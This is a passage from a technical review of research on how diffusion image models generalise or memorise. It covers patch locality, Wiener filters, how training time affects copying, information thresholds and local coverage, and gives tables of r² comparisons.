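The second pixel helps because it usually has a similar value. If σ² = 0.01, the weights become 0.97 and 0.02, because the first pixel is reliable enough on its own. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the second gets no weight at any noise level. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so. The best linear denoiser therefore uses a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise fades. Kamb and Ganguli had observed the same shrinking in trained CNNs.

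Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was similar for a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, in which attention connects every patch with every other, and both resembled the Wiener filter. On centred photographs of faces, the patterns were not compact, varied with the position of the pixel and followed correlations such as the one between the two eyes.

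Researchers ran a controlled experiment to test whether correlations in the training data determine which input pixels affect a U-Net's output. They added a large letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a colour chosen at random for each image. This left the average image unchanged but made all the pixels on the W vary together. They then trained a U-Net from scratch on these images. At lower noise levels, the input pixels that affected its output formed a W. The same architecture trained on the original images had used compact neighbourhoods, so the correlations in the data must have caused the change.

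They also used the filter to choose the patches in a local model, which removed the need to measure a trained network. The table shows the average r² between several predictions and the images from a trained U-Net:

| Source of the prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
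| Patches chosen by the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with other starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A negative value means the prediction is worse than a uniform image of average brightness. The square patches score only 0.30 on CIFAR-10, far below the 0.90 in Kamb and Ganguli's own tests. The two studies used different networks, and one reports averages and the other medians, so the ranking within the table is more informative than the values. For digits, a second network (last row) predicts the first almost perfectly, while the best formula accounts for only half the variation, so the formulas still miss much of it.

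Both groups agree that trained denoisers are local and that a local model can generate new images. They disagree about why the networks are local and whether equivariance matters. Lukoianov and colleagues found that letting patches move around the image did not improve their predictions. Some of Kamb and Ganguli's results also suggest that the data matters. On faces, their U-Net was best matched by a model in which patches stay in place, and on the other datasets by one in which patches can move. The architecture was the same, so the difference must have come from the images.

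The W experiment is limited because it used a network whose receptive field covered the whole image. A ResNet with a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels could not have learned a larger W, whatever the correlations in the data, so for such a network the architecture does restrict the result. In the abstract of their revised version, Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that architecture affects image quality, but see its primary role as capturing the locality already present in the data.

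Pixel correlations cannot be the whole explanation either. The ideal denoiser depends on the same training images, with the same correlations, and it makes copies. Lukoianov and colleagues derive locality by assuming that an input pixel affects the output in the same way for every image, which makes the denoiser linear. The correlations then determine which pixels it uses. But a deep network is not restricted to linear functions, so something else must stop it from learning the ideal denoiser.

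### Copying takes longer with more images

Training time may be the missing factor. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured fidelity by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is low when the embeddings of generated and real images have similar centres and spreads.

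The networks reached their best FID after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many images they were trained on. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, a network makes good new images, and this period grows with the training set. By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start to copy before it could generate good images.

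Networks with larger training sets take longer to start copying their images, but not because they see each image less often in a given number of steps. Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so that after the same number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The time until copying was still proportional to the number of images.

They also varied the size of the network from 1 million to 16 million weights. Doubling the width of the layers roughly halved both the time the network took to learn to generate new images and the time before it started to copy. The number of images needed to keep the two times apart hardly changed.

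Their explanation is related to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions first. The score of a finite training set has a smooth part, which is close to the score of the whole population of images, and a jagged part, which comes from the individual training images. To show that this produces two separate times, they analysed a network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. Along each of certain directions in the weights, the distance to the final solution shrinks as

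exp(−λτ)

where τ is the training time and λ is a constant of that direction, its eigenvalue. A direction with λ = 1 is therefore mostly finished at time 1, and one with λ = 0.001 at time 1,000. When there are many more weights than images, the directions that matter fall into two separate groups. Those with large eigenvalues capture the population, and their learning time does not depend on the size of the training set. Those with small eigenvalues capture the individual images, and their learning time is proportional to it.

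This analysis used random points with no image structure as data, so the theory explains the two times but not what good images look like. The analysis also shows that if there are enough images for the number of weights, the network cannot represent the ideal denoiser and will not copy however long training lasts.

Marion and Wu confirmed on CIFAR-10, with U-Nets of a different kind, that the number of training steps before copying begins is proportional to the number of images. They consider it mostly settled that training ends long before copying would begin, and that this is why large generators do not copy. At 300 steps per image, a generator trained on a billion images would begin copying after 300 billion steps, but this number is only an illustration because it depends on the network and the optimiser. With Adam, the optimiser most developers use, Bonnaire and colleagues saw the same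 two times on artificial data, but after far fewer steps.

### How much a patch reveals

Training time explains how long a network can avoid copying, but not which new images it makes in the meantime. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) return to the local model to ask when it copies. They describe denoising as a guessing game played separately for each pixel. The player sees only part of the noisy image, such as a patch, and calculates the probability that each training image was the source. The output is the pixel's average value over the training images, weighted by these probabilities.

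The outcome depends on how much the patch reveals about its source. Let I be this information, measured in nats. One nat reduces the number of candidates by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With n training images, the uncertainty that remains is

ln n − I if I is less than ln n, and 0 otherwise

Identifying one of 50,000 training images takes ln 50,000, or about 10.8, nats of information. If a patch provides 6 nats, about 50,000/e⁶ = 124 candidates remain, and the model outputs a blend of them. If it provides 12 nats, the source is certain and the model copies it. Hunt and colleagues prove this rule for very large training sets and patches. In simulations with artificial data, where they could calculate the information a patch provides (I), the remaining uncertainty followed the rule closely. For CIFAR-10 and faces, they could calculate only an upper limit on I, and the results were consistent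 with the rule.

The rule also determines how large a patch can be. When the noise is strong, each pixel provides information in proportion to 1/σ². A patch L pixels wide has L² pixels, so it provides an amount proportional to L²/σ². Setting this equal to ln n gives a critical width of

L_c ∝ σ√(ln n)

Patches wider than the critical width lead to copying. Much narrower ones leave out information that would help remove the noise, so the best width is close to the critical width. In one test with σ = 1, the best patches were 7 pixels wide. With a width of 5, the images were poor, and with a width of 15, the model restored a training image perfectly but failed on a new one. Going from 50,000 to 5 billion training images would increase the critical width by only 44%.

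The width of the Wiener filter also shrinks as the noise decreases, and Hunt and colleagues found that the two widths were close on three datasets. For natural images, a model can therefore use most of the neighbourhood where pixel correlations are useful without starting to copy. They attribute this to natural images having similar statistics at every scale. If this similarity were perfect, larger images would not require more training data. For real images it is only approximate, and the logarithm of the number of training images has to grow in proportion to the image width raised to a small power, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If 50,000 images were just enough at one width and the power were 0.2, twice the width would require about 250,000.

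The theory concerns the guessing game and not trained networks, so Hunt and colleagues compared the two. They trained U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers on 10,000 images, and recorded the median r² between their pictures and the local model's after 30 and 400 passes through the data:

| Images | Transformer, 30 passes | Transformer, 400 passes | U-Net, 30 passes | U-Net, 400 passes |
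|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| Digits | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| Clothes | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

This test is stricter than the original because the patch sizes were chosen by how well the local model denoised held-out images, without using the networks. The results also weaken the case that CNN architecture causes locality, since the transformers matched the local model at least as well as the U-Nets did.

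The agreement declined with further training in all eight cases. The networks may have learned relations between distant parts of an image, which the local model leaves out, or they may have begun to copy their training images. The r² values do not show which happened, but comparing the later pictures with the training images would. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out effects of architecture and learning, such as a preference for linear solutions.

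### An unexpected second descent

Marion and Wu fairly tested the account based on training time by drawing the curves they expected before running the experiment. They expected the objective to fall equally on training and test images until copying began, then keep falling on the training images while rising on the test images. They expected the distance between generated and real images, measured by FID and a similar score, to follow the same pattern.

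The objective behaved as predicted. The distances fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. In the middle of training, the network removed noise well but generated a collection of images that was far from the real ones. Double descent usually refers to the error on new data, but these distances rose and fell equally for the training and test images, so overfitting cannot explain the pattern.

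One possible explanation for the rise in FID was that the network learns to remove strong noise, which hides the overall layout, before weak noise, which hides details. Marion and Wu tested this by splitting the objective by noise level and found no meaningful pattern. They point out that the FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues show a similar rise, most clearly with 1,024 images, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set-up. But the rise did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, and its cause is unknown. A developer who stopped training during the rise would get worse images than one who stopped earlier or later.

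The experiment also exposed a weakness in FID, the usual measure of success. The distances from the generated images to the training images and to the test images stayed almost equal even after the network had begun to copy. This happens because if two sets of real images are 0.1 apart, the distances from any third set to each of them can differ by at most 0.1. A network that copies a varied selection of its training images therefore gets a good score on the test images too. FID can show that fidelity is high, but novelty needs a separate check.

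Marion and Wu repeated the training with different settings. More images delayed copying and improved the best fidelity that a network reached before copying began. Larger networks, with up to 201 million weights, started copying sooner but also had better fidelity. Adding images and adding weights change the ratio of weights to images in opposite directions, yet both improved fidelity, so the ratio cannot explain both novelty and fidelity. Smaller batches and larger step sizes also improved fidelity. Existing theory predicts that large steps help at the end of training, but Marion and Wu saw the benefit earlier, so this theory does not fully explain it.

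### Copies and new images from the same network

The same network can copy some training images and still generate new images, so a single starting time for copying is a simplification. Researchers have recovered training images from Stable Diffusion, a large generator that mostly makes new pictures. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) explains this by how many similar images surround each training image.

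Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn image is within a certain distance of a given one. Among n training images, about np will be that close. If p is one in a thousand and n is 50,000, the image has about 50 neighbours, and the model can blend them. If p is one in a million, the expected number is 0.05, so the image probably has no neighbours, and a model that generates anything near it will reproduce it. Merger and Goldt prove that the change from blending to copying becomes sharp when images have very many dimensions. Their proof uses a simplified version of the ideal denoiser with a fixed amount of smoothing, so it does not describe how a network learns.

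A test of this idea used U-Nets trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The networks copied isolated images more often. As the training set grew, copying disappeared from densely packed regions before sparse ones. The networks also copied more from classes with more varied images, as the theory predicts.

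Part of this effect could come from the way they counted copies. Like Bonnaire and colleagues, they divided each generated image's distance to the nearest training image by its distance to the second nearest. Suppose a generated image is 1 away from the nearest. If the second nearest is 20 away, the ratio is 0.05, and the image counts as a copy under a threshold of 0.1. If the second nearest is 5 away, the ratio is 0.2, and the image does not count, although it is just as close to its source. Merger and Goldt also calculated the ratios for real test images, which shows what to expect without copying, but this does not fully correct for imperfect copies. Measuring only the distance to the source would be a useful check.

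Duplicates are an exception to the rule, because they have close neighbours yet are known to be more likely to be copied. The theory doesn't cover them, since it assumes that every training image is an independent draw. Even so, the result qualifies Marion and Wu's view that the question of copying is mostly settled. A huge training set can delay copying on average but still leave unusual photographs at risk of being copied, and these may be the ones their owners most want to protect.

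### Which explanations compete

Locality could come from the network's architecture or from the statistics of the images. For networks that can use the whole image, the evidence better supports the statistical explanation. Transformers develop similar neighbourhoods without convolutions, and changing only the pixel correlations changed the neighbourhoods of a U-Net. Architecture still limits the neighbourhoods in networks with a small field of view. The wave-like patterns found by Kadkhodaie and colleagues also suggest that the data are not the only influence.

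Both accounts are compatible with the one based on training time. Pixel correlations determine which neighbourhoods are useful, and the order of learning explains why a network can use them for a long time before it fits individual images. The information threshold may connect the two. If copying began when a network's neighbourhoods had widened enough to contain more than ln n nats of information about the source, the threshold and the time copying starts would describe the same event. Researchers could check this by measuring the neighbourhoods throughout a run that ends in copying. If copying began while the neighbourhoods were still narrow, the local model would wrongly describe how trained networks come to memorise.

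Fidelity is harder to explain than novelty. A patch mosaic can have realistic fur and still not form a dog, whereas large generators usually get the whole animal right. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, uses artificial data produced by simple grammars to study how diffusion models could build images in levels, combining small features into larger ones. For such data, the number of examples needed grows as a power of the data's dimension rather than exponentially. The theory also predicts a sudden transition during generation, which experiments on images and text confirmed. This theory may be a better starting point for explaining whole objects, but it relies on handwritten grammars, and nobody has written one for photographs.
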